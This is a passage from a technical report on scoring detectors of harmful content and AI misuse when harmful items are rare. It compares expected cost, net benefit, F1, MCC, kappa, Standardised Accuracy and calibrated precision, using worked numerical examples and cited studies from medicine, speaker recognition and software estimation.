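If two detectors make the same number of errors on the same data, the one that flags more items gets the higher F1. In one of Ferrer's examples, 100 of 1,000 items belong to the class of interest, and a classifier makes 10 misses and 90 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.64 (the paper prints 0.62), far above the 0.18 for flagging everything. But it makes 100 errors, as many as never flagging would, so with equal costs its NEC is 1. An evaluator who wants to credit the classifier for its few misses can raise the cost of a miss. If a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, NEC falls to 0.55.

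MCC favours lopsided decisions. On a test set with 500 items in each class, a classifier with 225 misses and 225 false alarms has an MCC of 0.10, while one with 450 misses and no false alarms has 0.23. With equal costs for misses and false alarms, both have an NEC of 0.90.

Expected cost also works with more than two actions, which is useful when a service can pass a message, block it or send it to a reviewer. The operator assigns a cost to each action on each type of item, and the calculation is otherwise the same.

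Comparing a detector with the best fixed decision is useful even when misses and false alarms have equal costs. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (Estevez, Ortega and Miguel, 2026) tested 15 combinations of classifier and speech features. Fourteen had an accuracy between 64% and 72%, close to the study's figure of 69% for the share of people without depression. Seven of those fourteen had an NEC of 1.00 or more, which means they were no better than a fixed answer. The best combination had an accuracy of 82% and an NEC of 0.53. The study used equal costs to make NEC easier to compare with accuracy, but recommended a heavier penalty for misses in clinical use.

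### Speaker recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long used this method to score speaker recognition, the task of deciding whether a particular person is talking in a recording. NIST has run these evaluations since 1996, according to *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025).

NIST's *1999 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (1999) set the cost of a miss at 10 and the cost of a false alarm at 1, and assumed that the target speaker was present in 1% of trials. For its core test, NIST (2010) made the two costs equal and assumed a rate of 0.1%. It also divided each system's cost by the best cost obtainable "without processing the input data", which makes the score an NEC. NIST (2024) kept the equal costs and averaged the scores for assumed rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same two rates it used in 2016.

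When never accepting a match is the cheaper fixed decision, as it is in all these cases, the score simplifies to

NEC = miss rate + β × FPR, where β = (c_alarm ÷ c_miss) × (1 − π) ÷ π

The next table applies each year's values to the running example's error rates.

| Evaluation | Miss cost : false alarm cost | Assumed rate | β | Running example's NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 10 : 1 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.20 |
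| 2010, core test | 1 : 1 | 0.1% | 999 | 10.1 |
| 2024 | 1 : 1 | 1% and 0.5% | 99 and 199 | 1.6 (average) |

The same error rates can therefore look excellent or terrible depending on the assumptions. The comparison is a little unfair, because entrants know the values in advance and can tune their systems to them. NIST also calculates the lowest cost each system could have reached with the best threshold, which distinguishes a weak system from one whose threshold was badly set.

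NIST stressed in 2010 that its assumed rate was not the rate in the test recordings. *PreAct-Bench* made the same kind of adjustment by assuming a base rate of 8%.

### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers use a close relative of NEC called net benefit. It starts from a threshold probability t, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would act. A doctor who orders a biopsy when the risk of cancer is at least 10% is accepting up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For N patients,

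net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

In the running example, if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold is about 1% and net benefit is 0.0008. The detector is then as useful as one that catches 80 harmful items per 100,000 screened and raises no false alarms. Dividing net benefit by the base rate gives 0.80, which equals 1 − NEC when flagging nothing is the better fixed decision. Ferrer prefers NEC because the best fixed decision always scores 1, whereas with net benefit readers have to calculate that baseline separately.

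*The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) compares net benefit with F1 on four hypothetical tests for a cancer that 20% of patients have. The table uses a 10% threshold, and its last column adds the NEC for the same costs.

| Test | TPR | FPR | F1 | Net benefit | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 60% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.111 | 1.00 |
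| Sensitive | 90% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.144 | 0.63 |
| Highly sensitive | 95% | 50% | 0.48 | 0.146 | 0.61 |
| Extremely sensitive | 99% | 53% | 0.48 | 0.151 | 0.55 |

The test with the highest F1 has the lowest net benefit of the four, no higher than that of giving every patient a biopsy. Giving the true positive rate more weight in F1 can correct the ranking, but Assel and Vickers found that the weight needed changes with the disease's prevalence.

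In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures for models that estimate a patient's risk. They rated accuracy, balanced accuracy, J, kappa, F1 and MCC "inadvisable". They recommended net benefit or expected cost, alongside checks on how well the model ranks patients and whether its probabilities are right. They accepted the true and false positive rates only as a descriptive addition to these measures, and only if both are reported.

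The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the two criteria behind these ratings. A measure should be proper, meaning that a model with the wrong probabilities can't have a better expected score than one with the right probabilities. It should also either leave out the cost of errors or account for it correctly. Of the 32 measures, only F1 fails both criteria.

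ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours, shows why the first criterion matters. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a 10% threshold. A group of 894 women had 23% more cancers than the model's probabilities implied, so Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities. Accuracy at the 10% threshold then fell from 0.79 to 0.69, kappa from 0.59 to 0.39 and MCC from 0.63 to 0.48, while net benefit rose slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444.

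The corrected model identified about 13 more cancers and recommended advanced surgery for about 105 more women with benign tumours. That is about eight unnecessary operations per extra cancer found, just under the limit of nine implied by a 10% threshold. The same change lowers accuracy because it adds a net 92 mistakes.

This argument applies most directly to detectors that output probabilities and have a threshold based on costs. Many harmful-content detectors output only a score that can't be read as a probability. For those, the more relevant criticism is that accuracy, kappa and MCC don't account for the costs of the decision.

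### When nobody agrees on the costs

Doctors can at least compare the harm of a biopsy with that of a late diagnosis. A missed request for help with a biological weapon might come from a curious student or contribute to thousands of deaths, and there is no agreed way to assign it a cost. Even in medicine, Turney found it difficult to get information on the costs of errors, and *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a 2019 study that uses net benefit, states that the profits and losses in its formula are usually unknown and impossible to measure. Uptake of net benefit has also been slow. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, found that few studies calculate it.

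Papers on AI detectors often say that misses and false alarms differ in cost without saying by how much. *ScopeJudge* (2026) tests monitors that stop security-testing agents from acting outside their authorised scope. It describes a miss as a violation that happens and a false alarm as an extra request for human approval, then reports precision, recall and F1. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports miss and false alarm rates and says a good monitor should keep both low, but this doesn't help a reader choose between two monitors when one has fewer misses and the other has fewer false alarms.

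If the break-even ratio is published, readers don't have to decide exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one missed item. In the running example, they only have to decide whether a missed item is worse than 11 false alarms. Their answer may depend on whether a flag goes to a reviewer or straight to the police.

The same approach works for comparing two products. An earlier section described a cautious detector and an eager one with identical macro-F1 scores. In 100,000 items at a base rate of 0.1%, the eager one catches 18 more harmful items and raises 17,982 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is worse than 999 false alarms.

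If people disagree about the cost ratio, a publisher can plot cost or net benefit over a range of ratios. Clinicians from different countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds for the ADNEX model from 5% to 40%, equivalent to accepting between 19 and 1.5 unnecessary advanced operations per cancer. The model had a higher net benefit than either fixed decision across that whole range, so the clinicians could use it without agreeing on a threshold.

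Choosing a threshold involves a judgement about costs, even when the evaluation leaves them out. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, sets its threshold to miss as few attempts as possible while keeping the false positive rate below 0.1% on validation data. In effect, this rules out exceeding that limit, however many more attempts the detector would catch.

A limit of this kind makes sense when the number of reviewers is fixed, because false alarms do little harm until the reviewers run out of time, and a lot afterwards. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) takes this approach, citing earlier work in which people could review only 2% of an AI agent's runs. The operator can then catch as many cases as possible within the limit without estimating how much harm a miss does. But deciding how many reviewers to hire still requires that estimate.

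### Catastrophic harms

For the worst harms, a miss may cost so much that flagging everything becomes the best fixed decision. In the running example, this happens once a miss costs more than 999 times as much as a false alarm. If only one item in a million is harmful, a miss has to cost about a million times as much.

Suppose that one chatbot query in a million is a serious request for help with a biological weapon, and that refusing a harmless query costs $1. Suppose also that one missed harmful query in 100,000 leads to an attack costing $1 trillion, so a miss costs $10 million on average. All these figures are invented. Per million queries, never flagging costs $10 million and refusing everything costs about $1 million. A detector with the running example's error rates costs $1.01 million, almost all of it because it misses one harmful query in ten. Its NEC is 1.01, so it is slightly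 worse than refusing every query.

The detector's NEC depends almost entirely on the chance that a missed query leads to an attack. NEC would be 0.20 if that chance were a hundred times smaller and about 100 if it were a hundred times larger. Plotting NEC over the whole range wouldn't settle the matter as it did for ADNEX, because NEC is below 1 in part of the range and above 1 in the rest.

Ferrer treats an NEC above 1 as a sign that something is wrong with how the system makes decisions. Adjusting the threshold can fix this, so the operator doesn't necessarily have to shut the service down. If a lower threshold caught 99.9% of harmful queries at a false positive rate of 20%, the cost at $10 million per miss would fall to about $210,000, and the NEC to 0.21. Making false alarms less damaging, as Anthropic does by having a weaker model answer flagged biology questions, also strengthens the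 case for a low threshold.

The formula is least reliable for the policy of refusing everything, because it assumes that each refusal does the same damage. Refusing one harmless question in a hundred annoys some users, but refusing all of them removes the product and any good it does. Refusing everything therefore probably costs well above $1 per query, which would make the detector look better by comparison.

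The upper limit on the cost ratio is also hard to measure for these harms, because it depends on the miss rate. Cutting misses from 1% to 0.1% raises the limit tenfold, but a detector that catches all 300 harmful prompts in a test could still have a true miss rate of 1%.

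## What counts as guessing for a yes-or-no detector

Several of the scores described so far compare a detector with a guesser who ignores content, but they define that guesser differently. In Standardised Accuracy (SA), the guesser copies the value of another case. In Cohen's kappa, the guesser flags as often as the detector does. In normalised expected cost (NEC), the guesser gives the same answer every time, using whichever answer has the lower expected cost. When harmful items are rare, the choice of guesser can determine whether a detector looks better than guessing or far worse.

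Nobody seems to have reported SA for a detector of harmful content or AI misuse, and Shepperd himself used the Matthews coefficient when he later studied classifiers of software defects. The derivations and SA scores below are therefore this report's own, based on the 2012 formula.

### Standardised Accuracy for labels of 0 and 1

Let 1 stand for a harmful item or a flag, and 0 for a harmless item or a pass. The absolute residual for an item is then 0 if the detector labels it correctly and 1 if it doesn't. The mean absolute residual is therefore the share of wrong labels, which is the error rate, 1 − accuracy.

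The guesser labels each item by drawing an item at random and copying its true label. A guess is wrong if the two labels differ. The chance that the item is harmful and the drawn one harmless is π × (1 − π), and the chance of the reverse is the same, so

guesser's error rate = 2π(1 − π)

This formula lets an item draw its own label, as in the correction by Langdon and colleagues. With 1,000 items, the original scheme's factor of n ÷ (n − 1) would change the result by only 0.1%, so the figures below ignore it. Putting both error rates into the SA formula gives

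SA = 1 − (1 − accuracy) ÷ (2π(1 − π))

In the running example, one drawn item in a thousand is harmful, so the guesser flags about 100 of the 100,000 items. On average, it catches 0.1 harmful items, misses 99.9 and raises 99.9 false alarms, for a total of 199.8 errors. The detector makes 1,009 errors, so its SA is 1 − 1,009 ÷ 199.8, or −405%.

Shepperd and MacDonell wrote that a system that does worse than random guessing can't be said to predict at all. The detector fails badly by that standard, even though it catches 90 out of 100 harmful items and the guesser catches one in a thousand. The guesser scores better because it raises a tenth as many false alarms, and SA counts a false alarm as heavily as a miss.

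### Half marks for never flagging

The never-flag detector makes 100 errors, about half as many as the guesser, so its SA is about 50%. In general its error rate is π, which gives

SA of never flagging = 1 − π ÷ (2π(1 − π)) = (1 − 2π) ÷ (2(1 − π))

This is zero when half the items are harmful and approaches 50% as harm becomes rarer. When harm is rare, the guesser misses almost every harmful item, much like the never-flag detector, and also raises about one false alarm for each miss.

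On any one test set π is fixed, so SA is a linear rescaling of accuracy and always ranks detectors in the same order. A detector therefore still needs a precision above one half to beat the never-flag detector. In the running example, a change of 0.1 points in accuracy changes SA by about 50 points. Reaching an SA of zero is a little easier than beating the never-flag detector. With 90 catches and 10 misses, the detector could raise up to 189 false alarms before its SA fell below zero, which is a precision of about a third.

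Finley's tornado forecasts give a similar result. A guesser would have made about 100 errors on his 2,803 occasions. Finley made 95, which gives an SA of 5%. Gilbert's constant forecast of "no tornado" would have made 51, which gives an SA of 49%. Finley's accuracy would therefore have looked unimpressive under SA, as Gilbert thought it was, but the constant forecast would still have scored higher.

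The two Meta judges from an earlier section do no better. Their test set had 83 violations among 1,000 replies, so a guesser who flagged replies at random at that same rate would make about 152 errors.

| | Errors | SA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 153 | −0.5% |
| Judge B | 105 | 31.0% |
| Judge that never reports a violation | 83 | 45.5% |

On SA, judge A, which Collot and colleagues preferred, does slightly worse than guessing, and both real judges do worse than a hypothetical judge that would find no difference between any two models.

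SA gives more sensible results when harmful items are common. Anthropic's nuclear classifier, whose test prompts were about 73% harmful, has an SA of about 90%. A program that flagged every prompt would score about 32%. On a test set that is half harmful, SA equals both Youden's J and kappa, and every way of guessing scores zero on average. The next table shows how SA changes with the base rate when the running example's error rates stay the same.

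| Base rate | Accuracy | SA | SA of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.5% | 89.0% | 0% |
| 10% | 98.1% | 89.4% | 44.4% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 44.9% | 49.5% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | −405% | 49.9% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | −4,905% | 50.0% |

SA has no lower limit, so averaging it over several test sets, as publishers of guard models do with F1, could be very misleading. The five SA scores in the table average about −1,017%, almost entirely because of the last one.

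SA also fails Opitz's test for chance correction, because the best score a guesser can get depends on the base rate. With two classes, that score ranges from 0 to nearly 50%. Readers who know this could treat 50% as the pass mark for rare harms, but an SA of 40% would mislead anyone who assumed that any score above zero shows skill.

### Why the median matters

The half marks arise because the constant prediction with the smallest average absolute error is the median, the middle value when all the values are in order. If fewer than half of the items are harmful, the median label is 0, so the best constant prediction is to pass everything.

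Predicting the mean for every item does worse than the best constant prediction. The mean label is π, so the error is 1 − π on harmful items and π on harmless ones. The average error is 2π(1 − π), the same as the guesser's. Shepperd and MacDonell's claim that random guessing converges on the sample mean is therefore correct for labels of 0 and 1, though it is wrong for project costs.

The difference between the two constants also matters in the field SA comes from. *Agile Effort Estimation* tested Deep-SE, a deep-learning program that estimates the size of a programming task in "story points" from its description. Deep-SE had a smaller average error than the mean on 20 of 26 projects. It had a smaller error than the median on only 10, and only four of those 10 differences were statistically significant. The median had the smaller error on 11 projects, and the two tied on five.

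The original study of Deep-SE reported that it beat both constants on all 16 projects. When the replication repeated the comparison on the same data, Deep-SE beat the median on only eight. Retraining a deep-learning program can change its results slightly, but the median of a fixed set of numbers can't change. The replication traced the discrepancy to a probable fault in how the original study calculated the errors of its baselines. A mistake in a baseline can therefore exaggerate a new method's advantage as much as a mistake in the method's own score.

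### Relative error on yes-or-no labels

The mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE), the score that Shepperd and MacDonell wanted to replace, can't be used with yes-or-no labels. It divides each absolute error by the true value, which is 0 for every harmless item. A false alarm gives 1 ÷ 0 and a correct pass gives 0 ÷ 0, so the relative error is undefined for 99,900 of the 100,000 items in the running example.

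Leaving out the harmless items makes the calculation possible. A harmful item has a true value of 1, so its relative error is 1 if the detector misses it and 0 if the detector catches it. The average is the miss rate:

MMRE on harmful items = 1 − TPR

The running example scores 10%, the never-flag detector scores 100%, and a program that flags everything scores a perfect 0%. MMRE favours predictions that are too low when it is used for project costs, but here it favours flagging as much as possible because false alarms no longer count.

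Changing the labels doesn't solve the problem. If harmless items are labeled 1 and harmful ones 2, a false alarm has a relative error of 100% and a miss has one of 50%. A miss would then count half as much as a false alarm only because of the choice of labels. SA gives the same result with either pair of labels, since changing them affects the detector's errors and the guesser's errors equally.

### Probabilities, severity and counts

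SA was designed for numerical predictions, so a publisher could apply it to the score behind each flag. But if that score is a probability of harm, a detector can lower its expected absolute error by misreporting it. Suppose an item has a 30% chance of being harmful. A detector that reports 0.3 will be off by 0.7 if the item is harmful and by 0.3 if it isn't, for an expected error of 0.42. A detector that reports 0 has an expected error of 0.30.

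The same thing happens with a detector whose only information is the base rate. If it correctly reports π for every item, its SA is zero. If it reports that harm is impossible, its SA is about 50% when harm is rare. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* recommends judging probabilities by measures that don't have this flaw, such as the Brier score, which averages the squared errors. Because the errors are squared, reporting π scores slightly better than reporting 0, with an average squared error of π(1 − π) instead of π.

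SA and MMRE are better suited to severity ratings, although neither works well if most items are harmless and rated zero. MMRE still divides by zero, and a program that rates everything zero still has an SA of about 50%. Ratings of confirmed cases avoid both problems. Suppose investigators rate cases from 1 to 5 and each rating is equally common. A random guesser is off by 1.6 on average, so a model that is off by 0.5 has an SA of 69%. Rating every case 3 would give an SA of 25%, and a publisher should report that baseline alongside the model's score.

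MMRE can be calculated for these ratings, but it is a poor choice for deciding which cases to open first. Rating a case 5 when it should be 1 gives a relative error of 400%, while rating it 1 when it should be 5 gives 80%. A model that rates serious cases too low would therefore score better than one that rates minor cases too high.

Both measures can also assess estimates of how many violations occur in a country or a month. Relative error suits counts that vary widely in size, but MMRE still favours estimates that are too low. In the running example, using the 1,089 flags as an estimate of the 100 harmful items gives a relative error of 989%, while an estimate of zero gives only 100%.

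SA does not have that bias, but its guesser can be too easy to beat when the task is to estimate counts. If one country has 10 violations a week and another has 10,000, guessing one country's count for the other produces enormous errors. An estimate based only on the number of users in each country could then have a high SA.

### Five baselines for the running example

The next table compares the detector in the running example with five baselines. One is a hypothetical keyword filter that flags messages containing certain words, catches 40 of the 100 harmful items and raises 500 false alarms. The last two columns show how far the detector reduces the weighted error total compared with each baseline, calculated as 1 − detector's total ÷ baseline's total. One column weights all errors equally and the other counts a miss as 100 false alarms.

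| Baseline, per 100,000 items | Harmful items caught | False alarms | Reduction, equal costs | Reduction, miss = 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50 | 49,950 | 98% | 96% |
| Guesser at the base rate (SA) | 0.1 | 99.9 | −405% | 80% |
| Guesser at the detector's flag rate (kappa) | 1.1 | 1,088 | 15% | 82% |
| Best fixed decision, here never flagging (NEC) | 0 | 0 | −909% | 80% |
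| Keyword filter | 40 | 500 | −80% | 69% |

If a miss and a false alarm count equally, the detector's result ranges from −909% to 98%, so the choice of baseline can make it look far worse than guessing or almost perfect. If a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, the detector reduces weighted errors by 69% to 96%, and by about 80% against the SA, kappa and NEC baselines. Those three baselines catch almost nothing, so most of their weighted errors are misses, and the number of false alarms they raise makes little difference.

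This also explains when never flagging gets undeserved credit from SA. The cost of guessing at the base rate, relative to the cost of never flagging, is

guesser's cost ÷ never-flag cost = (1 − π) × (1 + c_alarm ÷ c_miss)

When harm is rare and both kinds of error carry equal weight, the ratio is close to 2, so never flagging incurs half the guesser's penalty and scores 50%. If a miss is weighted 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, the ratio is about 1.01 and the score falls to 0.9%. SA's main problem with rare harms is therefore that it weights both kinds of error equally. Replacing its guesser with the best fixed decision would remove the 50% score for never flagging, but the running example would still score below a detector that flags nothing.

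**Coin flip.** Comparing a detector with a coin flip shows whether its labels are related to the truth. The comparison doesn't require the base rate, which many publishers don't know. On a balanced test set, a coin flip is also as hard to beat as any other kind of guessing. For rare harms it is far too easy to beat, because it flags half the traffic, and even the never-flag detector makes 99.8% fewer errors. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) compares a baseline to a high-jump bar, which can't distinguish athletes from amateurs if anyone can clear it.

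SA tests whether a detector makes fewer errors than someone who guesses at the base rate, flagging the right number of items but picking them blindly. The best feature of this baseline is that it depends only on the test set, so a detector can't make it easier to beat by flagging more. Shepperd and MacDonell described random guessing as "the most naïve approach possible without being perverse". They knew other researchers had used the mean or median, but preferred a method that didn't require estimating anything from the data. The baseline is a problem for detectors because a guesser who knew harm was rare, and wanted to make as few errors as possible, would never flag anything.

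**A guesser at the detector's flag rate** flags as many items as the detector but picks them at random. Kappa uses this guesser as its baseline, so it shows whether the detector chooses items for review better than chance. Reviewers would find about one harmful item among 1,089 picked at random, whereas the detector's 1,089 flags contain 90. This comparison is fair for a team that has already decided how many items it can review, but it doesn't show whether that number is sensible. If the detector's false positive rate doubled to 2%, the guesser would also flag more, and its errors would rise from 1,187 to about 2,184. Kappa would fall, but the detector would still beat the guesser even if it flagged more items than reviewers could handle.

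The **best fixed decision** baseline shows whether using the detector is better than giving every item the same answer. Operators can choose to flag nothing or everything, but nobody would run a service by flagging at random. The method in *The Dutch Draw* also supports this baseline mathematically. It flags a random subset of items, choosing the subset's size to get the best average score. For accuracy, it is always best to give every item the more common label, so when harms are rare the method flags nothing.

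Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* that no other method that ignores content can do better on average. The proof covers any score that doesn't depend on the order of the items, provided the test items are in random order. Without that condition, a fixed list of answers could match the test perfectly. Statisticians who sort cases into groups call always choosing the more common label the "maximum chance criterion" and SA's guesser the "proportional chance criterion". They sometimes switch to the maximum chance criterion when the groups differ greatly in size.

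The best way to guess blindly depends on the score. For F1, the best strategy is to flag everything. In a dataset of 303 patients, 139 of whom had heart disease, this gives an F1 of 0.63. Van de Bijl and colleagues found that two standard machine-learning methods, a decision tree and k-nearest neighbours, scored below that baseline on a test portion of the data. Flagging everything also gives a true positive rate of 100%, so no detector can beat the baseline on that score, and the rate can't be judged by itself.

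Publishers who don't know the base rate or how bad a miss is can't work out how high this bar is. The comparison is also little help in judging whether a new detector improves on an old one.

A company thinking of buying a detector usually already has a tool, such as a keyword filter or last year's model, that can serve as the baseline. Comparing the two shows what the new detector adds. In the running example, the new detector catches 50 more harmful items than the keyword filter and raises 499 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is worse than about ten false alarms.

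Comparing the detector with the filter can also show how small an improvement is, which comparing it with blind baselines would not. Suppose the company could tolerate only 500 false alarms, the number the filter produces. If it ran the detector on a random half of the traffic, it would catch 45 harmful items, five more than the filter. Raising the detector's threshold might work better, but the company could tell only if the publisher reported the error rates at that threshold.

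*Linear programming as a baseline for software effort estimation* makes the same case for research on software costs. It blames conflicting results in the field mainly on a lack of rigorous benchmarking, and argues for testing every new method against accurate and robust baselines. It proposes a simple linear programming model as one such baseline, and compares it with an earlier one that fits a linear equation to past projects.

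An existing method can be a weak baseline too. *Agile Effort Estimation* also compared Deep-SE with an older method that classifies tasks mainly by the words in their descriptions. Deep-SE had the smaller average error on 14 of the 26 projects, the older method on nine, and they tied on three. But on 14 projects the older method's average error was the same, to two decimal places, as the error from always guessing the median, so beating it there was no harder than beating a constant. A publisher could likewise make a new detector look good by comparing it with a poor keyword filter.

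Using rival models as baselines also makes papers harder to compare. Van de Bijl and colleagues note that the best available model can change quickly, and that researchers often can't reproduce older ones because the code is unpublished or retraining is too expensive. They recommend keeping these comparisons and adding a universal baseline.

Readers can calculate the expected errors of all four blind baselines in the table from a yes-or-no detector's confusion matrix, because it contains the base rate and the flag rate. The matrix doesn't show how a keyword filter would have done on the same items, so a publisher with room for only one baseline should run the filter and publish its confusion matrix next to the detector's.

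## Whether a test score still holds when harmful cases are rarer

A confusion matrix depends on how many harmful items researchers put in the test set. Harmful cases are hard to find, so researchers collect as many as they can and add a convenient number of harmless ones. Chicco and colleagues describe the same practice in medicine, where the share of sick patients in a data set often depends on how many healthy controls the researchers added. A detector tested on such a set may then screen traffic where one item in a thousand is harmful.

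### How the scores change with the base rate

Kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) both depend on the flag rate, which itself depends on the base rate:

f = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Substituting this into the earlier formulas gives

kappa = 2π(1 − π) × (TPR − FPR) ÷ (π + (1 − 2π) × f)

MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √(π(1 − π) ÷ (f(1 − f)))

The next table applies them to the running example, with its true positive rate of 90% and false positive rate of 1% held fixed.

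| Base rate | Accuracy | SA | Kappa | MCC | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.5% | 89.0% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 98.1% | 89.4% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 44.9% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | −405% | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | −4,905% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.9% |

Kappa and MCC hardly move between 50% and 10%. They start to fall steeply when the base rate gets down to about 1%, the detector's false positive rate, because false alarms then begin to outnumber catches. When harmful items are much rarer than that, the formulas simplify to

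kappa ≈ 2π × J ÷ FPR

MCC ≈ J × √(π ÷ FPR)

Each further tenfold drop in the base rate therefore cuts kappa about tenfold and MCC about threefold. Scores on a test set with 10% harmful items don't show this decline, even though many people would call such a set imbalanced.

Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, plot MCC against the base rate and get an umbrella-shaped curve. However good the classifier is, MCC falls to zero as the base rate approaches 0% or 100%, unless one of the classifier's error rates is exactly zero.

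### Stable or blind to rarity

Supporters of Youden's J see its main advantage as staying constant when harmful cases become rarer, provided the detector's error rates on each class stay the same. Chicco and colleagues imagine two published classifiers for the same disease. One labels 70% of both sick and healthy people correctly in a test where half the people are sick. The other labels 80% of both groups correctly in a test where only 5% are sick. The second classifier is better but has the lower MCC, 0.3 against 0.4, so a reader comparing the papers by MCC would choose the wrong one, while a reader using J would choose correctly.

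Collot and colleagues require that any score used to choose a judge not depend on the base rate. Kappa badly fails this requirement in the bottom row of the table.

Critics of J can point to the same row, where J is 0.89 both when the detector's flags are almost always right and when they are wrong 99 times in 100. J also doesn't show the false positive rate. A detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 10% has the same J as the running example and the same accuracy on a balanced test. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision is 1.0%, compared with 8.3% for the running example.

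Unlike J, which describes the detector itself, kappa and MCC describe how it performs on a particular mix of harmful and harmless traffic. No company's traffic has the mix found in a typical test set, so a kappa from that set doesn't describe performance on real traffic. Chicco and colleagues generally favour MCC, but say that ignoring it may be best when the share of positive cases in the data is arbitrary.

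Guesné and colleagues propose calculating MCC as if half of all cases were positive, which gives

balanced MCC = J ÷ √(1 − (TPR + FPR − 1)²)

In one example, a model for classifying chemicals becomes more accurate on both positives and negatives when its users restrict it to familiar compounds. Its ordinary MCC still falls from 0.52 to 0.38, because the share of positives rises from 60% to 90%, while its balanced MCC rises from 0.54 to 0.61. Balanced MCC makes test results comparable, but like J, it doesn't reflect how rare positives are, so for the running example it is 0.89 at every base rate.

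### Robust versions of kappa and MCC

*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* raises a different objection to kappa and MCC, which concerns what happens when engineers choose a threshold to maximise them. In one simulation, the share of positive cases fell from 30% to 1%. The threshold with the best MCC caught 77% of the positives at the start and only 32% at the end. The paper's remedy is to add a constant, d, that stops the factor multiplying J from shrinking towards zero:

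robust kappa = J × (d + 2π(1 − π)) ÷ (d + π + (1 − 2π) × f)

robust MCC = J × √((d + π(1 − π)) ÷ (d + f(1 − f)))

Setting d to zero gives the ordinary scores, and a very large d gives J. With d at 0.1, the threshold with the best robust MCC still caught 70% of the positives when they made up 1% of cases. But it flagged about 7% of the negatives, compared with 0.6% for the threshold with the best ordinary MCC, so its precision was about 9% instead of 35%.

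The robust scores are less useful for reporting because they don't reflect the drop in precision as harmful cases become rarer. When the base rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the running example's precision falls from 8.3% to 0.9%, but its robust kappa (d = 0.2) and robust MCC (d = 0.1) both stay at 0.85.

Those two values of d also guarantee that the best threshold will flag any item whose features are more than six times as common among harmful items as among harmless ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, items at that limit include about 166 harmless ones for each harmful one. Anyone who picks d is therefore deciding how many false alarms to accept to catch one more harmful item, a number that cost-based scores require users to state explicitly.

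### Chance correction and the make-up of the test

Correcting a score for guessing doesn't make up for an unrealistic test set. The figures published for the nuclear classifier imply an SA of about 90% and a kappa of about 0.91. Both look excellent, but they come from a test set in which 73% of the prompts were harmful.

The classifier raised no false alarms on the test's roughly 80 harmless prompts, but with so few prompts, its actual false positive rate could still be 3%. The table shows what three possible false positive rates would mean, with the true positive rate kept at 94.8%.

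| False positive rate | Kappa on the test | Kappa at a base rate of 0.1% | SA on the test | SA at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 90% | 97% |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.16 | 90% | −403% |
| 3% | 0.89 | 0.06 | 88% | −1,403% |

The three cases are almost impossible to tell apart on the test prompts, but in deployment they range from a nearly perfect detector to one whose false alarms far outnumber its correct detections. Neither 90% nor 0.91 describes how any of them performs there.

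### Calibrated precision

If only the proportions of harmful and harmless items change, the correction is simple. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, a paper from the payments company Worldline, calculate what precision would have been if the test set had contained a chosen share of positives, π₀. They leave the catches as they are and multiply the false alarms by a weight:

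calibrated precision = catches ÷ (catches + w × false alarms)

w = π(1 − π₀) ÷ (π₀(1 − π))

Here π is the share of harmful items in the test set. Suppose the publisher in the running example tests the detector on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items. It catches 900 of the harmful items and raises 10 false alarms, so its precision on the test is 98.9%. For a deployed base rate of 0.1%, w is 999, because each harmless test item has to represent 999 harmless items in deployment. The 10 false alarms become 9,990 and precision falls to 8.3%, which matches the earlier precision formula.

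Before this formula, researchers could get a similar result by discarding positive cases at random until the data had the desired proportion of them, then averaging over many attempts. Siblini and colleagues found that the two methods agreed closely on a set of credit card transactions, 0.17% of which were fraudulent. The formula uses all the data, which matters when harmful examples are scarce.

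Calibrating precision to a fixed base rate also helps an operator work out why a detector's precision has changed. If the running example's precision fell from 8.3% to 4.3%, harmful items might have become half as common, or the false positive rate might have doubled. Precision calibrated to a base rate of 0.1% would stay at 8.3% in the first case and fall to 4.3% in the second, and only the second would call for work on the detector.

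For a planned launch, Siblini and colleagues suggest setting π₀ to the lowest base rate the operator expects, to see the worst case. They warn against choosing π₀ arbitrarily, because it determines how much false alarms count and therefore which detector scores best. Guesné and colleagues recommend 50% for comparing models across data sets, but using 50% for rare harms would return the running example's precision to 98.9%.

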